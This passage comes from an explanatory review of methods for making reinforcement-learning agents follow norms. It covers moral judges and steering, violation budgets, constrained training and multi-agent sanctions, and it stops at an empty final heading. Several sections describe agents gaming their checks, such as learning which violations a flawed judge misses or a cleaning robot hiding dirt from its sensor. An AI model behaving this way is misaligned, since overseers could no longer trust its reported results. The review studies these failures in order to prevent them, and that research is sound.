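Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience". It works like the policy shaping in Jiminy Cricket, except that its judges score immorality, power-seeking and harm to well-being separately, and each score has its own weight and threshold.

This requires training a new agent whenever the norms change. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to avoid that by steering agents that had already finished training on points. They trained a separate judge for each kind of violation on one set of games and used it on ten others. During play, the program mixes two sets of probabilities:

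probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × judge's probability

At α = 0 the agent decides alone, and at α = 1 the judge does. Suppose a courier would go through the garden with probability 0.9 and the judge assigns that move 0.1. With α = 0.5, the courier still trespasses half the time, and with α = 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Mixing therefore makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

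In the results, points are relative to the total available in each game, and violations are relative to random play, which is set at 100:

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100.0 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.67 | 162.1 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
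| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| True labels choose the action | 13.1 | 82.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues claim that their method aligns agents better than training with a conscience does. The claim holds from α = 0.5 upwards if violations are the only measure. They point out that α = 0.5 lowers violations by 62 compared with the agent trained on points. But choosing actions at random lowers them by the same 62, so a reduction in violations is not enough to show alignment.

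Training clearly does better than steering at equal violations. The agent with a conscience and the agent steered at α = 0.2 both score about 106 on violations, but the first earns 27.65 points and the second 19.2. Measured from the level of random play, the agent with a conscience keeps 89% of what the original agent had learned to earn, and the lightly steered agent keeps 41%. Adding light steering to the agent with a conscience makes it worse, because its points fall from 27.65 to 18.3 while its violations fall only from 105.7 to 104.0.

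### Steering in the wrong direction

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents towards violations, to show that their method works in both directions. Oddly, at α = 0.2 this reduced violations by the agent trained on points, from 162.1 without steering to 107.8. Its points fell to 19.3, almost exactly as far as when the judge steered it towards good conduct.

At α = 0.2, nearly all of the drop in violations occurred whichever way the judge steered the agents, and the direction accounts only for the difference between 107.8 and 106.0. Most of the apparent improvement must come from something both versions share, probably that the steered agents play less skilfully and so earn fewer of the rewards the games offer for bad conduct.

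The loss may come from how the program turns the agent's values into probabilities. It uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their sum. If two actions have values of 20 and 15, the better one gets a probability of over 99%, but if the values are scaled down to 0.20 and 0.15, it gets only 51%. The agent would then choose almost at random even before the judge had any influence. Testing the softmax step without a judge would show how much of the loss it explains.

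The judges did affect the violations they targeted, especially at high α. With α = 0.8, steering against killing lowered it to 74, and steering towards killing raised it to 144. At α = 1, killing fell to 50 and the intention to harm to 47, about half the level of random play.

Total violations fell much less, partly because each agent had a judge for only one kind. The games often offer a choice between wrongs, such as deceiving somebody instead of killing them. Mujtaba and colleagues found that less killing tended to go with more deception and spying. A courier steered only against trespassing might start lying to customers about why their parcels are late.

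The loss of points at α = 1 is expected because the agent's knowledge of the game then has no influence. Most scenes contain no violation of the targeted kind, but the judge still ranks the actions based on meaningless differences. The conscience uses a threshold and leaves such choices to the agent. The two methods therefore differ in their use of a threshold as well as in when they apply the judge. With a threshold added after training, the agent might keep more points, though it would probably still lose some, as Neufeld's score-trained Pac-Man did when a filter stopped it from eating ghosts.

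Steering after training is practical because one set of judges can serve many agents and a designer can change the target without retraining. This flexibility also makes good training easy to undo. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents with a conscience towards killing, killing rose from 102 to 163, as high as in agents that never had a conscience.

### How often a flag is right

Mujtaba and colleagues' judges have an average accuracy of 88.8% and catch 89.6% of violations on average. But because violations are rare, a flagged action is less likely to be a real violation than these figures suggest.

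Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions (5%) are violations. A judge that catches 90% of the violations flags 45 of them. If it also flags 11% of the 950 compliant actions, it raises about 105 false alarms, so only about 30% of its 150 flags are correct.

For some norms the real figures are much worse. The data contained nearly 100 examples of trespassing and almost 20,000 actions without it. The judge for trespassing caught 97% of the trespasses, but judging from its published scores, only about 7% of its flags were right. For physical harm, which is far more common, the figure is about 45%. Mujtaba and colleagues had trained the judges on equal numbers of violations and innocent actions, which probably made them flag too often.

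False alarms are especially harmful when the judge's flags go into the reward, because a text judge scores every step and not just every delivery. Suppose the street route takes 30 steps, all innocent, and the garden route takes 20, one of which is the trespass. With the judge from the example, the average number of flags is:

street: 30 × 0.11 = 3.3
garden: 19 × 0.11 + 0.9 ≈ 3.0

The permitted route along the street collects more flags than the forbidden one through the garden because it is longer. Raising the weight λ therefore makes the garden more attractive, and no value of λ can make the street the better route.

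A less sensitive judge would do better here. If it caught only 60% of trespasses but flagged just 1% of innocent steps, the street route would average 0.3 flags and the garden route about 0.8. Any λ above roughly 10 would then make the street the better route. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately prioritize catching violations because, they argue, false alarms only make an agent more cautious. That priority may be reasonable for steering, but it would be a poor choice for a penalty that adds up over a long route.

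With policy shaping, false alarms don't accumulate in this way, because the judge only has to distinguish between the actions available at one moment. At the gate, subtracting a large constant from the value of each flagged action keeps the courier out of the garden if the judge flags the garden but not the street. If the first judge's errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.89, or about 80%. If the judge flags both, both values drop by the same constant and the courier takes the shortcut. False alarms elsewhere send it on detours, which lose time but don't make the garden more attractive.

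A real judge's errors are correlated because it gives the same sentence the same score every time. It may flag the same harmless alley and miss the same garden on every delivery. An agent that learns from these verdicts can discover which violations go unpenalized and commit them.

### Newer models in the same games

The language models in these experiments are old or small. The judge in Jiminy Cricket was correct on only 63.4% of a set of hard everyday moral questions. Mujtaba and colleagues used LLaMA 2 7B, a model from 2023, as a player, and it earned 12.84 points, barely more than random play. Prompting it to behave morally lowered its violations from 103.6 to 97.0 and left its points almost unchanged, but it had few points to lose.

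*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) showed that later language models can make progress in the Jiminy Cricket games. The models played the same 25 adventures for up to 500 steps, with no norm term and no judge. The researchers measured progress by story checkpoints instead of points, and added up the severity of harmful actions. These results are not comparable with those from 2021 because the runs were longer and the progress measure was different.

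| Model | Progress | Progress with hints | Harm | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 got equally far, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm, so much of its harm can't have been necessary for progress. With the games' original hint booklets, o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm. A more skilful player may need fewer violent experiments to find out what works. These results suggest that a capable agent could give up a lot of harmful conduct without losing much progress, which is encouraging for norm terms.

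All four models are now more than a year old. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, describes a risk index that includes MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from *TextQuests*. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at the time, scoring 33.6 on a scale where lower is safer. That score averages six tests, including jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer dangerous virology questions, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves in games.

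A current language model would probably judge actions much better than RoBERTa did, especially if it read the whole scene. But it would need far more compute, because policy shaping requires a judgment of every available action at every step. Recognising violations is also a different skill from avoiding them. In *NormGym*, the small language model learned to judge other agents' moves but never completed a test episode without breaking the norm.

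## Violation budgets and priority rules instead of a fixed penalty

Even with a judge that never makes mistakes, a designer who uses a fixed penalty must decide how many points to deduct for each violation. It may be easier to decide how many violations are acceptable. The choice between these approaches also affects the results, because no fixed penalty can produce some of the compromises a designer might want.

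### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a courier makes ten deliveries per shift and can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Points per shift | Trespasses per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the street | 150 | 0 |
| Cross the garden with urgent parcels only | 165 | 4 |
| Always cross the garden | 200 | 10 |

The middle policy gains less per trespass because sorting out the urgent parcels takes time, but the gardener and the customers might still agree on it. With a penalty of λ per trespass, it is worth 165 − 4λ, compared with 150 for the street and 200 − 10λ for the garden. It beats the street only if λ is below 3.75 and the garden only if λ is above about 5.8, so no λ makes it the best policy. As λ rises past 5, the best policy switches from ten trespasses to none.

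On a graph of points against trespasses, the straight line between the street and garden policies passes through 170 points at four trespasses, and the middle policy lies below that line. The convex hull contains only the policies that are best for some weight, so it leaves out the middle policy. The Pareto front includes the middle policy because neither of the others matches or beats it on both points and trespasses.

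*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example from mining. One site yields one mineral, a second yields another, and a third yields smaller amounts of each. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if it would not be the most valuable site at any prices per kilo for the two minerals.

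The gaps also appear in experiments. In a treasure-hunting game in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Q-learners with 11 different weight settings missed much of the Pareto front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated results instead of a weighted sum, missed only one solution.

A courier can get around this limit by choosing at random. If it follows the garden policy on 40% of its shifts and the street policy on the rest, it averages 170 points and four trespasses, which beats the middle policy. Roijers and colleagues prove that, on average, mixtures of policies on the hull can always match or beat any policy off it. A designer who cares only about long-run averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring the middle policy. The gardener may still prefer the middle policy, because it never brings more than four trespasses in a shift, while the mixture sometimes brings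 ten.

### One reward or several

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require decisions that consider several factors, which may conflict, and that maximising a single expected utility is poorly suited to such decisions. They propose keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. For the couriers, the rule might be to avoid injuring anyone, then to keep trespasses within a limit, and only then to maximise points.

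The opposing view is Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that whether this is true depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. If the goal is one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. For example, a penalty that applies only to trespassing with ordinary parcels would produce the middle policy. But the designer has to know in advance that this is the policy to aim for.

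A single reward can express much less if it has to rank all policies. Skalse and Abate consider rankings that depend on the expected return for each objective, and prove that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards can. This excludes priority orderings and limits on violations, except in a few degenerate cases. They prefer this stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank flawed policies correctly.

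Suppose a clumsy courier earns 40 points per shift and never trespasses, while a skilled one earns 150 and trespasses once in 1,000 shifts. A rule that puts compliance first ranks the clumsy courier higher. A fixed penalty of λ points per trespass gives the same ranking only if λ is above 110,000. If the skilled courier trespassed once in a million shifts, λ would have to be above 110 million, so no single λ is large enough for every such comparison.

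The example supports the theorem but also shows a problem with strict priorities. Few designers would give up 110 points per shift to prevent one trespass in a million shifts. A limit above zero avoids this problem by treating all policies within the limit as equally compliant and ranking them by score.

### Capping the average number of violations

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training objective:

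maximise the average score, subject to average violations ≤ d

The designer chooses the budget d, and the training program finds the weight. The agent still learns from the game score minus λ for each violation, but after each batch of episodes the program adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average violations − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent stays under budget, though never below zero. Starting λ at zero also keeps the agent from facing the full penalty early in training.

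The designer no longer has to estimate how many points an agent gains by trespassing. If a new shortcut doubles that gain, λ keeps rising until trespassing is no longer worthwhile.

However, the adjustment doesn't always settle on a good policy. Suppose the budget is two trespasses per shift, η is 0.1, and the courier chooses only between the street and garden policies, switching as soon as the other becomes better. At first λ is zero, so the courier trespasses ten times and λ rises by 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. After seven such updates, λ is 5.6 and the courier switches to the street. λ then falls by 0.2 per update until it drops below 5, and the courier returns to the garden. From then on, one garden shift follows every four street shifts. This averages two trespasses per shift, but a designer who stops training gets a courier that trespasses either ten times per shift or never.

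Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general weakness. In their example, an agent moves between a central place and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this.

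Their remedy is to keep adjusting λ after training. The agent receives the current λ as an input and learns how to act for each value. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, and that the average score falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy meets every requirement by some margin. The courier would keep alternating between street and garden shifts, which meets the requirement on average, but the gardener may still object to the garden shifts.

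### Specifying behaviour in a video game

Roy, Girgis and colleagues tested constrained training for video game characters at Ubisoft's research lab La Forge (*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). An agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a visible marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time.

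The first experiments used fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight made the agent look at the marker often enough, and many of the agents also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements together, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

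With constrained training, the designer specifies an event and how often it may happen. The event counts as 1 on steps where it occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of steps where it occurs. A limit such as "in the garden on at most 1% of steps" is easy to understand, and the designer can set it without first training an agent to find realistic values. The choice of unit still matters, because a courier could meet this limit by dawdling on the street until at most 1% of its steps were in the garden. A limit per delivery would prevent that.

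The method needed two repairs, the first for weights that grow without limit. Roy and colleagues deliberately imposed an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The weight had kept growing during the impossible phase, and learning became unstable and collapsed. Rescaling the weights so that they and the task weight always add up to 1 prevented this.

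The second problem resembles that of the waiting agents in *NormGym*. When the researchers imposed five requirements at once, the agent met them all but failed the task. They therefore added a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and it learned to meet all the requirements, including the new one. It learned faster when the weight on this success requirement also multiplied the ordinary task reward, which guided it towards the goal step by step. This version also succeeded in a larger open world with four requirements, after up to 50 million steps.

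These results are a good reason to let the training program find the weights, but the comparison with fixed penalties isn't entirely fair because the agents with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps, while those with five requirements trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 failures may have come from too little training.

### One violation in ten episodes, or ten in one

Couriers who behave differently can look equally good under a cap on the average number of trespasses. Suppose one courier crosses the garden once per shift and earns 155 points each shift. Another keeps to the street for nine shifts, earning 150 points in each, then crosses the garden ten times in the tenth and earns 200. Both average 155 points and one trespass per shift.

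To distinguish them, the designer can use a utility, a function that turns a score and a number of violations into one value. Suppose the score counts in full with up to one trespass and not at all with more. The result depends on whether the designer averages before or after applying this utility:

| Order of calculation | One trespass per shift | Ten trespasses in one shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then apply the utility | 155 | 155 |
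| Apply the utility to each shift, then average | 155 | 135 |

In the second row, the second courier's tenth shift is worth nothing, so the courier's average is 9 × 150 / 10 = 135. Researchers call the first order "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". The order makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. It also doesn't affect whether an agent meets a budget of zero, because violation counts can't be negative, so an average of zero requires zero violations in practically every episode.

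*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each order makes sense. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about average power use and delay. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how good their own outcome is likely to be, and good results for other patients don't make up for a bad one. A third option is to apply the utility to every step, which suits harms such as car crashes, where one hard impact is much worse than many light ones.

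They also argue that one problem can involve several of these timescales. A toxic substance, for example, can harm a worker through one large dose, the total over a month, or small doses over years, and a schedule that guards against only one of these may allow the others. Similarly, ten crossings of the garden in a day might destroy a flower bed, while one crossing a day for months could wear a path across the lawn.

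A budget per shift is therefore not always stricter or kinder. If the first crossing in a day does nearly all the damage, ten crossings on one day do less harm than one on each of ten days. The designer has to know how the harm grows with the number of violations.

### Training an agent on a budget per episode

A budget per episode makes the value of an action depend on what the agent has already done. If a courier is allowed one trespass per shift, using it may be worthwhile, but a second trespass makes all its points worthless. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility of the total return can't be split into the next reward and the rest. The usual Bellman equation therefore doesn't hold, and many standard methods can't use such a utility directly.

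The remedy is similar to the memory that a reward machine provides. The agent receives its running totals of points and violations as extra inputs. Its reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward = utility of the totals now − utility of the totals one step earlier

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode if the utility starts at zero. They resemble the potential differences that can't enforce a norm, but they replace the game's reward instead of adding to it, and the final utility isn't reset to zero.

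A program can also enforce a hard cap by ending the episode or removing the forbidden action once the agent uses up its budget. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) considers a cleaning robot that can hide dirt from a sensor or pick it up without delivering it to the bin. It shows that if the program allowed at most K such events, the sensor would credit at most K more pieces of dirt than the robot disposed of in every episode. Osei tested only a fixed penalty, which stopped the robot from hiding dirt, but the robot delivered only two of the four pieces.

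### Four training methods in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared budgets per episode with the other methods in Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and makes better tools. They defined three dilemmas:

- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
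- In Sustainability, wood is valuable, and every unit beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation. Closer kills count as self-defence.

The researchers trained agents in four ways. The first subtracted 10 points per violation, and had versions in which the episode ended at the first violation, ended at the fourth, or continued regardless of violations. The second used five different weights for violations. The third adjusted λ to meet an average budget of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode.

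The fourth applied a utility to each episode. For a budget of k violations, it was

utility = gate × score − c × violations

where the gate is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (k + 0.5 − violations)))

With a violation budget of k = 1, an episode keeps 99.8% of its score after one violation and 0.2% after two. The charge c was 1 point for budgets of one or more, and 10 points for a budget of zero. An agent that has earned 30 points and then kills a second animal gets a reward of about −31 on that step, and any points it earns afterward add almost nothing to its reward.

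Including control experiments, the study comprised 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs for every setting. The researchers compared all the agents in a version of the game that recorded violations without penalising them or ending the episode because of them. They counted deaths from changes in the creatures' states at every step, because Craftax's own achievement record includes only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode and would have hidden repeated killing. The count could still miss a death if a new creature took the same slot in the game's memory within that step.

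#### The same averages

Without any norm term, the agent scored 37.1 points and killed a peaceful animal in 95% of No Killing episodes. Near-complete compliance lowered the score to between 30.9 and 31.9, a loss of about 16% at the strictest level of compliance. Singh and colleagues report this loss under every method, though the tightest budget they set for the adjusted penalty still allowed an average of one violation every two episodes.

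On a plot of average score against average violations, all four methods lay on roughly the same curve. This is mathematically expected, because no method can achieve better averages than mixtures of policies on the hull. A per-episode budget therefore could not have beaten well-chosen weights on these averages.

The 16% loss may be partly due to discounting during training. The changes in utility add up exactly only without discounting, and the main runs used γ = 0.99. At the same level of compliance, the per-episode method did about 3 points worse in No Killing with discounting than without it, though discounting helped in Sustainability.

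#### Different worst episodes

The methods differed in how they spread violations across episodes. For No Killing, Singh and colleagues compared three agents with similar scores, using about 2,400 episodes for each:

| Training method | Average score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
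| Adjusted penalty, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget per episode worked as intended. The agent often killed one animal but almost never a second, and no episode had three deaths.

The comparison with the fixed-weight agent is less informative than it looks, because that agent used the lightest of the five weights and committed almost twice as many violations per step. Part of its worse tail therefore reflects more killing overall. Another fixed-weight agent, with a score of 32.9, averaged 1.18 violations in its worst tenth of episodes.

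The adjusted penalty is a fairer comparison because its score and violation rate were nearly the same. The difference there is statistically clear but small. That agent's budget was an average of 0.5, so nothing in its reward singled out the second killing. It probably avoided most second killings because it gained so little from them. When the researchers raised the budget per episode from one to two and then four, the average score didn't rise (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), while the worst tenth went from 1.04 violations to 1.50 and 2.10.

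The per-episode budget also did not perform detectably worse than the adjusted penalty. Compared with the agent without a norm term, the budget agent lost 2.9 points and the adjusted-penalty agent lost 2.7. With only three runs each, the uncertainty was more than a point either way, so a modest extra loss could have gone unnoticed.

The per-episode agents could see their running totals, a possible confound, so the researchers gave the same information to agents trained with fixed weights. At a score of 32.5, these agents averaged 1.12 violations in the worst tenth, close to the 1.18 without the extra information. This suggests that the utility, not the extra input, kept the per-episode agents within their budget.

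In Sustainability, the gap was much larger. At a score of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the agent with a per-episode budget and 3.73 for the agent with the adjusted penalty. The budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, and the other agent did so in 55%. The budget agent's figures are consistent only if its three runs differed widely, because in any run where a tenth of the episodes had two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least two. The penalty for a violation within the budget was almost as large as the gain from it, so the agent had little reason to use its budget. One strong fixed weight did best on average score and average violations in this range.

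Proportional Force didn't test the methods, because even without a norm term the agent killed distant enemies on only about 14 in every million steps. The evidence for per-episode budgets therefore comes from two dilemmas in one game.

#### A learned utility that ranked worse episodes higher

Singh and colleagues also tried to learn the utility from examples instead of writing it down. They collected episodes from agents they had already trained. In each pair of episodes, they labelled the better one according to their own rule, which put compliance before score. They then trained a small neural network to reproduce these preferences.

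In No Killing and Sustainability, the examples included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations respectively, and the learned utility fell as violations increased. In Proportional Force, no example had more than one violation, so the network learned that one violation was worse than none but had to extrapolate to larger numbers. For episodes with a score of 40, it assigned a utility of −26.2 to one violation and −21.9 to three, so the worse episode ranked higher. Agents trained on this utility scored about 1.5 points less than those trained on the written rule and were no safer.

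## Shared scores and sanctions among several learning agents

When several couriers share a score, the designer has to decide how to divide the penalty for a trespass, a question that doesn't arise with a single courier. If the penalty is divided wrongly, trespassing again gains more points than it loses.

### Who pays for a trespass

Suppose four couriers work at the same time and each receives the whole team score as its reward. When one of them crosses the garden, the team earns 5 extra points, so every courier's reward rises by 5. The effect of a penalty of 10 depends on who pays it:

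| Who pays | Result for the crosser | Result for each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| The crosser pays 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | +5 |
| Each courier pays 2.5 | 5 − 2.5 = +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Each courier pays 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −5 |

Splitting the penalty fails because the crosser receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the penalty. If the program split the points as well, the crosser would gain 1.25 and lose 2.5, and the penalty would deter again. With n couriers, a split penalty has to be n times as large as one the crosser bears alone. If the detector registers half of all trespasses, the minimum penalty for four couriers rises from 10 to 40.

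Penalizing only the agent that crosses onto the lawn deters that agent, but its teammates still gain from any trespass, so they have no reason to prevent one. If the detector attributes the trespass to whichever agent is on the lawn, they could gain by pushing a teammate through the gate.

Penalizing everyone removes that temptation, but each courier then loses points for trespasses it didn't commit. Suppose that early in training every courier crosses on half of its trips, and each crossing, whether its own or a teammate's, changes a courier's reward by 5 points. In a team of four, a courier needs about 6 trips with a crossing and 6 without before the effect of its own choice reaches twice the standard error. In a team of 100, it needs about 200 of each. Its teammates are also learning. As Du and colleagues point out, each agent experiences the others' progress as a change in its environment,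 so the courier's older comparisons may no longer hold.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward keeps the team's interest in the reward but removes much of this noise. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

difference reward = team score − team score without this agent

If the team score already includes a penalty of 10 per trespass, the team earns 60 when all four couriers take the street and 65 − 10 = 55 when one crosses the garden. Without the crosser, the other three would have earned 45, so the crosser's difference reward is 55 − 45 = 10 for the garden and 60 − 45 = 15 for the street. Each teammate's difference reward is 15 either way, because the trespass affects the team score equally with or without that teammate and cancels out.

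The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the team score by the same amount. The difference reward also includes the agent's effects on its teammates. If a courier delivers a parcel worth 15 but blocks the gate, so that a teammate misses a delivery also worth 15, the courier's difference reward is 0, while a reward based only on its own deliveries would be 15.

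The difficulty with difference rewards is calculating the score the team would have earned without a given agent. Designers can use a formula in a simple game, but have to estimate the score in other games. Difference rewards also don't identify which agent is to blame. If one courier pushes another into the garden, removing either of them would have prevented the trespass, so both lose the full 10 points.

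Devlin and colleagues tested the method with 100 agents on a beach divided into five sections. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at x = 7. The best arrangement puts 7 agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. An agent that leaves the crowded section for one with 7 agents moves from a section worth almost nothing to one worth 2.55, but lowers the total by about 0.02. It will therefore move if its reward is the value of its own section, but stay if it receives a difference reward.

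Over 30 runs, agents with individual rewards did worst, those with the team score did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did better still. Adding a potential made learning up to 23.8 times faster, but this potential specified which section each agent should go to, so it already contained much of the solution. The game had no norms, but a norm term in the team score would reach each agent in the same way as the rest of the score.

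### Envy, guilt and influence

Other designs add a term that depends on how an agent relates to the rest of the group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalise unequal rewards. They decided against simply rewarding the group's total, partly because of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent can do little and still collect what its teammates earn. In their design, agent i among N agents receives

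rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term works like envy, taking points from an agent when others earn more than it does, and the β term works like guilt, taking points when it earns more than others. Since agents rarely earn points on the same step, the program compares running totals that give older rewards less weight.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose the couriers kept their own earnings, and one earned 20 by crossing the garden while the other three earned 15 each. Guilt would subtract only 0.25 points from the crosser's reward, far too little to deter it. Envy would subtract about 8.3 points from each of the others' rewards, giving them a strong reason to reduce the crosser's earnings.

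In one of their games, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted water source, and cleaning earns nothing. When all five had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned. In another game, agents can destroy an orchard by picking too fast. A single agent with the envy term was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining the others. Each fine took 1 point from that agent and 50 from its target. The group picked more apples but lost much of the benefit to fines. The guilt term avoided those losses but worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit those that did.

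Neither term would protect the garden. If the couriers share one score, their rewards are always equal and both terms are zero. If they earn separately, the terms are also zero when everyone trespasses equally. The formula doesn't include the gardener's losses in either case.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for affecting what others do. After each action, the program calculates the probabilities of another agent's next moves given that action, and compares them with the average probabilities over the actions the first agent might have taken instead. The reward grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

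In the apple-and-cleaning game, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so a teammate could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside the teammate's own field of view. In both games that Hughes and colleagues had used, groups with influence rewards earned significantly more in total than groups without them.

However, Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways. Suppose a teammate walks through the depot gate with probability 0.9 if a courier steps aside and 0.1 if the courier blocks it. If the courier is equally likely to do either, the average probability is 0.5, and both actions earn an influence reward of about 0.37. The game's own points therefore have to favor stepping aside over blocking the gate.

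### Paying agents to punish

The agents can also enforce a norm themselves. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the points for hitting another agent with the beam depend on whether it carries the mark for eating a forbidden berry:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The game gives no reward for compliance. Agents have to learn that a berry worth 4 points may lead to a loss of 35, so the expected loss exceeds the berry's value once the chance of punishment is above about 11%. But other agents deliver the punishment, and they must first learn to aim the beam.

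This affected the order in which the agents learned. Each population had 12 agents, 8 of which played in each 1,000-step episode. The agents soon stopped hitting most unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. Agents trained without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents can learn from an automatic penalty from the first episode, but punishment by peers works only once the peers have become competent.

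The second taboo, on a harmless berry, gave the agents more practice at punishing. Late in training, groups with both taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than groups with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. The groups with both taboos had a higher total return only in the middle of training. Some groups with one taboo, but none with two, relapsed into hitting innocent agents.

### Learning what the group punishes

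In that game, the software decides which berries are forbidden. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents develop their own norms. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that looks at another agent and predicts whether the group would punish it. The classifier trains on every occasion when one agent could have hit another, including those when it didn't. The agent then receives an extra reward:

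- +α if it hits somebody whom its classifier expects the group to punish
- −β if it hits somebody whom its classifier expects the group to leave alone
- 0 if it hits nobody

Agents again receive no reward for compliance. A hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from play for another 25 steps.

In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green one, and every other berry is worth 1. Planting takes time, so each agent has an incentive to eat what others have planted. The researchers set α at 0.2 and β at 0.4. In the other game, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean, α was 1, β was 2 and an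 apple was worth 1.

In both games, agents with classifiers coordinated better and earned more reward than agents without them, even after subtracting the reward they lost when hit. The number of hits didn't fall, and in the cleaning game it rose, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents hit. In the berry game, the most common colour eventually filled more than half of the sites on average.

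In some runs the agents settled on a poor norm, planting blue berries, which none of them preferred. If they happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and further punishment sustained the norm.

The classifiers also had to stop learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they kept learning in the cleaning game, returns rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason for the fall is that a successful norm removes the evidence that it exists. Once nobody trespasses, for example, nobody punishes trespassing, and a classifier that keeps training may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it.

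### False accusations and profitable violations

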